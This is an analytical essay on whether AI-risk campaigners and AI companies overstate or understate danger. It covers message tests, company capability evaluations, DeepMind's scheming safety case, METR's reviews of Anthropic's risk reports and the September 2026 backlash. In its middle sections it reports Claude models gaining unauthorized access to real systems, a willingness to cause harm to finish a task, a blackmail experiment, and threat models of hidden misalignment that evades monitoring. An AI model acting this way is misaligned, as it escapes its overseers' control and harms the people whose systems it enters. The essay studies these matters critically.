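Talking about extinction seems to be a poor way for campaigners to win support, which suggests that winning support isn't their only reason for doing it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which was most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and which was least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

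The abstract overstates this by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". According to the main text, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only which messages people prefer to others, so a message that comes last can still be persuasive. Nobody in the study signed anything. Each theme had three messages, so one that performed badly could sharply lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

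In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 100 Americans, including 20 friends and family members, each read one of four short texts warning of AI catastrophe. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between texts were not statistically significant. Wilson called it a "definitive finding" that such texts can change minds, but the evidence is far from definitive because the study had no control group and participants could easily guess the answer Wilson hoped for.

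MIRI and ControlAI talk about extinction even though it tests badly, which counts against the idea that they choose their message to please an audience. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation and one for the campaign agency Blue State, recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for laws that would also reduce the larger risks. Even if every statement in such a campaign were accurate, campaigners who mainly fear extinction would be giving the public a reason other than their main one. The critic suspected ControlAI of doing this in its deepfake campaign.

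### What donors reward

There is little direct evidence on whether donors push these groups to exaggerate or reward them for accuracy. A group could test this by repeating the lobbying-letter experiment that Miller and Krosnick described, sending AI donors appeals that differ only in how alarming they are. No AI safety group appears to have published such an experiment. Funders also don't publish records that would show whether groups with more careful claims are more likely to have their grants renewed.

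MIRI's fundraiser suggests that alarming messages don't guarantee donations. It raised $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million in matching funds, which together made up 57% of its $6 million target. MIRI had said beforehand that it didn't know how many past funders would support its move from research to public warnings, so it seems to have changed its message without being sure donors would follow. A single fundraiser with an ambitious target doesn't support much broader conclusions.

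A few funders could have a large influence if they chose to. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, 4,872 people and organizations have given to the institute, but Open Philanthropy alone has given $15.9 million, nearly three times as much as the next largest recent contributor, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

When donors do get an evaluation, it tends to measure reach. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) compared the group's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. It judged ControlAI's outreach among the most cost-effective options for donors who already take extinction from ASI seriously. ControlAI likewise tells supporters how many lawmakers it has briefed and how many have spoken publicly about extinction. A lawmaker who repeats a claim with its caveats counts the same as one who leaves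 them out. Accuracy is hard to judge partly because, as Campos and Schiff explain, the harms these groups warn about lie in the future, so donors get little feedback on whose warnings were right.

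## Safety assurances that go further than the evidence

AI companies have more reason than campaign groups to tell people that AI is safe, because they sell the models they test. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety work on the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on their tests for dangerous abilities. The companies mostly concluded that their models were not yet dangerous. Stein-Perlman judged that the reports mostly failed to support this, because many scores looked high and the companies rarely explained what score would have worried them.

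### Strong results without a threshold

OpenAI's report on its model o3 is a good example. OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning scores were getting too close to the maximum to be informative. It matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which put them just below the level it classed as high risk.

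That conclusion depends on the score at which a model would start to help novices, which OpenAI didn't state. If the threshold was the experts' score, o3 had already reached it. If it was higher, OpenAI should have explained why beating experts wasn't enough. And if written tests can't measure how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, o3's results weren't evidence of safety either. OpenAI may still have been right, since novices with AI did no better on the core tasks in the later laboratory trial, but it didn't have that evidence when it reached its conclusion.

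The other two companies left similar gaps in their evidence. DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but it published results from only six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said one biology test was too saturated to rule out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on the same test and didn't mention its earlier judgment. In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although one of its systems had solved 70% of them.

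A low score can also mislead if the testers didn't get the model's best performance. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and METR got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Repeated attempts matter because users can often make them too. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, though this only helps a user who can tell which try worked.

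Stein-Perlman admitted cherry-picking the examples of poor testing because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. In the most extreme example, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score on a set of hacking tests from 5% to 100%. The model wasn't dangerous even with the higher score, so Meta's conclusion was right, but its test could not support it.

### DeepMind's safety case

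A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, DeepMind published one about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, which would be enough to rule out such harm if both are necessary.

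In the paper's abstract, DeepMind's researchers wrote that a model that fails these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. In the main diagram, they wrote that the model "could not" cause severe harm. The second claim is more certain and also much broader, because it covers harm from misuse and mistakes as well as scheming.

Six outside reviewers spent about four months of working time on the argument and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They thought DeepMind had probably meant to cover only misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, but that its top-level claim was much broader. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm" or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

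The reviewers' most serious objection was to the premise about stealth. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It labeled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes.

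CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, and an AI that sabotaged a system on purpose would have to make the change look innocent. But that might take only enough stealth to get one bad change past a tired colleague, which is much less stealth than DeepMind's argument requires.

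The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning clearly enough to criticize, which few developers do. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when deciding to release Gemini or had written it as a research exercise, and the overbroad claim matters much more if the company relied on it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed ratings of the danger from its own models. In August 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in a 186-page report. METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the training meant to align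 the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic's argument relies heavily on its models having limited ability to hide their aims. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere was "very unlikely". It cited four lines of evidence, each of which made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak findings can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Four that each halve the odds, for example, cut them to one-sixteenth. But if Claude models were good at hiding their aims, both the alignment tests and the clean record of earlier models would be misleading. In the worst case, all four findings would fail together and provide no more support than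 one. The report's limitations include the possibility that the models were better at concealment than Anthropic believed.

METR saw a fuller version of the report than the public did. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public version was therefore more reassuring than the company's own document. Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep the examples private, because details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But it could have told readers that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse.

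METR's independence was limited too. Its reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company to act as a check, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Such ties are a reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic more than its criticism.

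METR's reasons for agreeing have also become weaker over time. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted a low risk rating partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited abilities. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These happened during security tests with safeguards deliberately turned off, so they don't directly contradict the record of public use, but they make that record less reassuring.

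The evidence was even weaker for another risk, that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic rated this risk very low in February 2026. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Most of the tests were saturated, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

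By August Anthropic was less confident. It set the point of concern at a doubling of the pace of progress and wrote that its models had not reached that point, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR later got much more access to non-public data and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

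### Low ratings beside loud warnings

During the same period, Anthropic and its staff warned the public about AI. The ratings in the table cover only the risk that Anthropic's models would act harmfully on their own.

| Period | Anthropic's rating | Warning at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" | A senior researcher was "very worried" about aligning future models |
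| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Models with Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills could have severe consequences if they spread |
| August to September 2026 | Low | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could direct a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |

The first pair of documents is consistent. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the sabotage risk from the models in use that summer. Evan Hubinger, who had reviewed the report inside the company, published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) a month later. Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was worried about the models that would come after them.

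The April texts are about different dangers. The warning concerned people who might use the model to attack others, while Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) excluded intentional misuse. Anthropic was also assessing how much one model would add to the danger from later ones. Its example of a very large effect was an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which would raise a 10% likelihood to at least 15%. Someone could think Mythos Preview very unlikely to have this effect and still find the original 10% terrifying.

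The third pair is harder to reconcile. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the September warning, which came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He was warning about future systems, so the warning doesn't contradict a low rating for the models that existed in July. But Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the next report or two might have to cover the systems Amodei had in mind, which makes the distinction between present and future models less reassuring.

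In April Anthropic had also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring and security, and wrote that they reflected a standard of rigor that "would be insufficient for more capable future models". By August its staff were heavily using an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The low rating therefore depended on Anthropic having raised its standards in four months. Anthropic reported improvements, but METR's October review suggests that they were not enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

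The wording makes these comparisons difficult. A hurried reader could easily miss that a change from "very low" to "low" is an increase in risk, and neither term has a percentage attached. If "low" meant one chance in a thousand, Amodei's warning would imply a very rapid change, but if it meant one in twenty, many people would not find it reassuring. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify.

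### Assurances that Anthropic took back

Anthropic's clearest gap was in a letter to Congress, where it wrote that the July incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic instead blamed a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues": motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It noted that it had described both issues in earlier system cards.

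The letter is defensible if read very literally, because a model can break into a computer to finish its assignment without having a goal of its own. Most members of Congress would have taken the letter to mean that the model had behaved properly and the setup was at fault. The misconfiguration explains how the models got onto the internet but not what they did there. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in a test where staff had deliberately given it internet access.

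Anthropic later backed away from the letter. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better but defended its overall record by listing safety measures that had cost it money.

One of those measures was its "very strong biological safeguards". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an exception that the company itself had disclosed in August. For 11 months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors, who had 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic downgraded its February assessment as a result. Amodei's description may well be accurate for ordinary customers, but for six months the company's published assessment had been more reassuring than the facts warranted.

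### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. US law lets investors sue if such a filing contains a false statement or omits an important fact, so it is a useful check on what a company says elsewhere. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which is close to what it wrote in its April risk update.

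Reporters treated the filing as extraordinarily alarming. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. But those pages also cover regulation and keeping staff, among other things, so their length doesn't show how much attention Anthropic gave to catastrophe. After reading the full text, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded instead, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

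Omitting a risk that later materializes could lead to an expensive lawsuit, and listing extra risks costs almost nothing, so a company has a strong reason to mention every serious risk and little reason to estimate how likely each one is. The filing therefore shows that Anthropic considered catastrophe possible enough to disclose, which is consistent with both the low rating in August and Amodei's warning in September.

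## The warnings of September 2026 and the backlash

On September 8, 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from the company and warned that AI could kill everyone. Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic and said he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. His posts had 115 million views by the next day and 173 million by September 25. Critics on the left and the right accused people who gave such warnings of doing it for money or power. On September 14, President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

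### What each of them claimed

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes Coxon's posts, in which he forecast that self-improving AI would soon lead to "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic confirmed the claim about developers' beliefs within a day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet.

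Coxon was talking about a period ending around 2030, and Hubinger about one ending in 2036. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years implies about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", so the number was one employee's estimate, but readers could easily take it for Anthropic's because Hubinger had just written "we". The estimate did not contradict Anthropic's "low" rating from August, which covered only existing models.

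The fact that Anthropic's staff believe something is not evidence that it is true. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) complained that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence, and that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. The second complaint goes too far. No company had announced an AI system that could improve itself unaided, but Anthropic had reported in April that Claude completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input, though that was still far from software that can hack anything.

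In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei asked companies to coordinate to slow AI progress. Because he runs Anthropic, the essay is the closest of these warnings to an organization's position. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to "pace" development, as more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had in July. The digital rights group Fight for the Future described the company heads as calling for a "pause", a stronger demand, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

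Trump's post was the most absolute of the four statements. He wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the word implies that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. The evidence is against this, because Hubinger and others had said the same things in technical forums for years. Whether AI could take over is a separate and much harder question.

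### Profit, rivals and present harms

Within days, critics were again arguing that alarm works as advertising, as critics had about GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and cited reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or at most a few months.

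Coxon is a poor example of this. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He owned no shares because his stay was short, which also means he had less experience of Anthropic to draw on. His resignation isn't evidence of the motives of people who stayed, such as Amodei.

Azeem Azhar, an AI investor, wrote that if Anthropic really believed in the risk, it had better disclose it in the filing for its share sale. Anthropic did so in October, but disclosing a risk is easy, so the prominence it gave the risk is more informative. A company that expected talk of extinction to raise its share price would have reason to stress the danger, but Mowshowitz thought the filing played it down. This is only moderate evidence against the charge that the warnings were advertising,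 because a company can impress investors through the press and leave the filing to its lawyers.

A second charge is that large companies want regulation because it would burden smaller rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and tech figures allied with Trump have made a version of this charge. These political committees, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, accuse AI safety groups of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has nearly the opposite worry, told the newspaper that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would really hurt them.

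OpenAI's leaders are on both sides of this dispute. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that discourages AI regulation. But Altman endorsed pacing, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged the industry to slow down two days before Coxon resigned. These positions don't look like a single corporate plan, but a law can protect large companies even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. Fight for the Future's position allows for that possibility, since the group distrusts the executives, takes the danger seriously and wants rules that don't end up "entrenching the largest players".

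Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a more partisan criticism, aimed at the evaluators. It described METR as Anthropic's favored evaluator and compared the field to what it calls the censorship industry. It also objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR worked with RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. METR's closeness to Anthropic is a fair concern, but its chief executive's view on immigration has no bearing on whether METR's evaluations are accurate. The next month, METR published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report.

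Marx and Jones also argued that talk of extinction hides harms that AI companies are already causing, such as environmental damage and copyright theft. Events that fall don't support the strongest form of this argument, since by mid-October eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, made a more limited complaint in April. Hickok said that funding for the opposing camps had polarized the subject, so that policymakers either embraced "AI safety" or rejected it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

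### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On September 5, three days before Coxon resigned, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist and YouTuber, published a video about being offered money to warn that AI will kill us. It became the best-known example supporting the charge of a paid campaign. On September 6, Worrall (2026) publicized the video on the climate-skeptic site Watts Up With That, in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*.

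*谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?"), published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 in 2026, gives the fullest retelling. In this account, a lobbying firm that would not disclose its funder offered Hossenfelder a high fee. The firm had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how much fear to show on camera. She turned the offer down. She also said that other people pay creators to promote optimism about AI, and that most such deals stay secret. The title of Worrall's post mentions only payments to promote doom.

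Hossenfelder's video is the only first-hand account of the offer. The retelling doesn't name the firm or its client, so outsiders can't inspect the script or ask either of them for their side. Neither the retelling nor the blog post that defended such offers connects this one to Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei.

The defense came from the physics blogger 4 gravitons in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* (2026). The blogger wrote that the people who "apparently" approached Hossenfelder were effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds malaria nets and work on AI risk. Donors have always paid for educational programs, the blogger argued, including children's shows on American public television. On this view, the pitch was a mistake only because Hossenfelder's audience wants her independent judgment, and it would have been reasonable for a YouTuber who just explains what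 others have found.

The comparison with public television fails because the two handled disclosure differently. As the blogger notes, public television named its funders on air before thanking "viewers like you", while the firm reportedly refused to name its client. A grant to explain a subject also leaves the presenter more freedom than a finished script does. If Hossenfelder described the offer accurately, the objection to it applies whether or not AI is dangerous.

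### Paid creators on both sides

Other campaigns are better documented:

| Organization | What it pays for | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sponsored YouTube videos | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two of them |
| Future of Life Institute | Creators' projects on AI safety | 30 projects, with plans to spend $100,000 a month |
| Future of Life Institute | A campaign for regulation, including ads in key states | $8 million |
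| Build American AI | Optimistic posts by creators | $5,000 a post |

The last two rows come from 虎嗅网, which is inconsistent about the $8 million, saying in one place that it was for advertisements and in another that it was for recruiting ordinary people to spread the message. The recruitment page asked for construction workers, teachers, parents and veterans. One advertisement features a mother talking about her child's suicide, so a group known for warning about extinction was campaigning on a present harm.

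Paying creators works, at least for reach. One sponsored video got about 200 times as many views as everything on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and early 2026. Creators don't have to agree with the message. Hank Green, whose program *SciShow* ran a ControlAI-sponsored episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'".

The clearest exaggeration in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report came from Drew Spartz, a creator looking for viewers. His video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment did badly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views. The word had some basis in the study's more contrived test, in which models could leave an executive to die. The newspaper doesn't report that anyone paid for the new title.

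Some critics concluded from the existence of paid campaigns that the whole alarm was bought. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026), a post on the conservative site Hot Air, reposted an Issues & Insights editorial stating that the sudden panic "can't be organic" because someone is always behind a hot topic. The editorial offered little other evidence, and the warnings it cited, by Stephen Hawking twelve years earlier and by AI executives three years earlier, make the alarm look less sudden.

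Fortune (2026) had a simpler explanation for why Coxon's warning spread, which was that many people were already angry at AI companies by September 2026. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, most people were still amazed by ChatGPT, and data centers were not yet a political issue.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The most widely discussed defense was Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, called the stories about advertising, distraction and shutting out rivals "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

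Alexander's first claim is that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned". In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That is good evidence that the worry exists outside the companies, but Alexander would also need a comparison with company staff to show that outsiders are equally worried. The survey also doesn't show that outsiders agree with Hubinger, whose estimate covered only the killing of all humans within the next ten years. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. The survey and the Inquirer can both be right, because a researcher can put the eventual chance of such an outcome at 10% without expecting it soon.

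Alexander's examples of independent experts are less independent than they look. He says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, just after saying that Hinton had quit Google to give his warnings. Alexander also lists Paul Christiano among those who left the industry, although Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) had reported five weeks earlier that Christiano was joining OpenAI's board. Still, both men were outside the companies when they gave the warnings Alexander quotes. The survey is the stronger evidence, since nobody chose its respondents for their opinions.

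Alexander's second reason is that company leaders were worried about the risk before they started their companies. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in tech and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was discussing the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said in an interview that he hoped rival organizations would cooperate on safety. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI companies that would work with an international body similar to NATO.

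This nearly disproves the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude, but it doesn't show whether he or his colleagues later sharpened their wording. Someone who was sincerely afraid in 2013 could still choose the most striking phrase in 2026 because investors or lawmakers are listening. Testing that would require comparing the public statements with internal estimates from the same dates. The 2017 proposal doesn't refute the charge about shutting out rivals either, since a coalition of leading companies could exclude newcomers whatever its founders intended.

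Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The political response supports him. The day after Coxon's post, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, which no company selling AI would want. But companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies, so a plan's stupidity is only weak evidence that nobody tried it.

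### The organized part of the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) turned the accusation of a paid campaign back on critics of AI safety. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. Johnston sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had appeared before Coxon resigned but became much more common immediately afterward.

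Johnston concluded that accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House had produced and amplified much of this. They included Leading the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political groups involved. The White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left whose *AI could kill all humans!* (2026) called the warnings "psyops" by the companies.

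The method can show who in the sample posted what and when, but not what share of all criticism came from the industry, because Johnston looked for accounts that were already promoting these attacks. Keyword searches miss critics who use other words, and AI tools can misread sarcasm or miscategorize tweets. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, because posts with more than 100 million views would have set off many independent reactions on the same day. A tie to the industry doesn't show that anyone was paid, and an investor who opposes regulation may sincerely think the warnings are wrong.

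Johnston is also a participant in the dispute. In January, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) suggested that similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers were part of a coordinated effort against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. The September article concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI. It is most convincing as evidence that both sides run organized campaigns.

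### Whether the warnings gained support

The warnings gained attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. But people can pay more attention to a warning without believing it. Fortune overstated the response when it cited "over 100 million accounts on X" as evidence that extinction had become an acceptable political subject. The figure was for views, and one account can view a post many times.

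Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do. The day before, Coxon had told Fox News, in an interview quoted by The Daily Wire, that countries had "no other choice but to cooperate internationally". That was an answer for lawmakers, and it gave ordinary viewers little help.

Campaign money also moved toward the safety side. Leading the Future had started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it disclosed no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while super PACs that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign funds. Coxon's resignation can't explain most of this, since it came only three weeks before the quarter ended. Most Americans already supported rules for AI in April, when the Seismic Foundation was reporting that the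 public ranked existential risk last among its AI concerns.

Trump's position changed more than his post suggested it would. In October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control". Model control is close to the danger he had called a hoax. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The warnings had put loss of control on the government's agenda but had not produced the laws that Coxon and Amodei wanted.

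Exaggeration is a poor explanation for the backlash as a whole. The main accusations were at least a year old. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon of OpenAI had accused safety advocates of hidden motives. None of the four attacks described above disputes a particular claim, such as Hubinger's 10%. Partisanship explains words like "woke", but the alarm crossed party lines. Fortune named Sanders and the Republican Ted Cruz among the politicians who responded to it, and Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader had endorsed the same declaration on AI that spring.

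Financial and political interests best explain the organized part of the reaction, because groups that stood to lose from regulation were among its most active promoters. Those interests don't explain the reactions of Stewartson, Tenbarge or Jones, who distrust the companies and would probably have distrusted even a perfectly calibrated warning from them. Jones still thinks AI could help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and complains that "perpetual hyperbole" makes people take those risks less seriously.

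## What exaggeration does to trust: experiments and a worked example

Jones complains that hyperbole makes people take real dangers less seriously, which raises the question of how much a warning should change the mind of someone who can't check it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability from new evidence, gives the answer for an ideal listener. Experiments show how far real listeners differ from that ideal, and they can isolate the effect of a single error, which the surveys after Climategate could not.

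### How much a warning is worth

Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% chance of being real. A group that investigates such dangers warns about 90% of the real ones and 20% of the unreal ones. When the group warns about this one, the chance that it is real becomes:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 ÷ 0.27, or about 33%

Then the listener discovers that the group actually warns about 60% of unreal dangers. The same warning now gives 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%. The reason is easier to see with 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real:

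| | Warns about 20% of unreal dangers | Warns about 60% of unreal dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real dangers | 90 | 90 |
| Warnings about unreal dangers | 180 | 540 |
| All warnings | 270 | 630 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 33% | 14% |

The group catches as many real dangers as before, but each warning is less likely to be correct. If a precaution costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 20%. The listener should therefore act on the warning at 33% and ignore it at 14%, even when the danger is real. Reassurance can become uninformative in the same way. If a company calls 90% of its safe models safe and 90% of its dangerous ones too, customers can't use its assurances to judge which models are safe.

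However, 14% is still more than 10%, so the arithmetic doesn't support entirely dismissing a group's warnings because it has exaggerated, unless the group warns as often when there is no danger as when there is.

The model assumes that the listener knows how often the group warns about unreal dangers. In practice, people have to guess this from a few cases, often ones the group's critics selected. The model also treats every warning as a plain yes, though a group could say "5%" or "almost certain". It ignores warnings that prevent the harm and so look false afterward, and it doesn't cover listeners who blame every similar-sounding group for one group's exaggeration.

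### Fair warnings that look false

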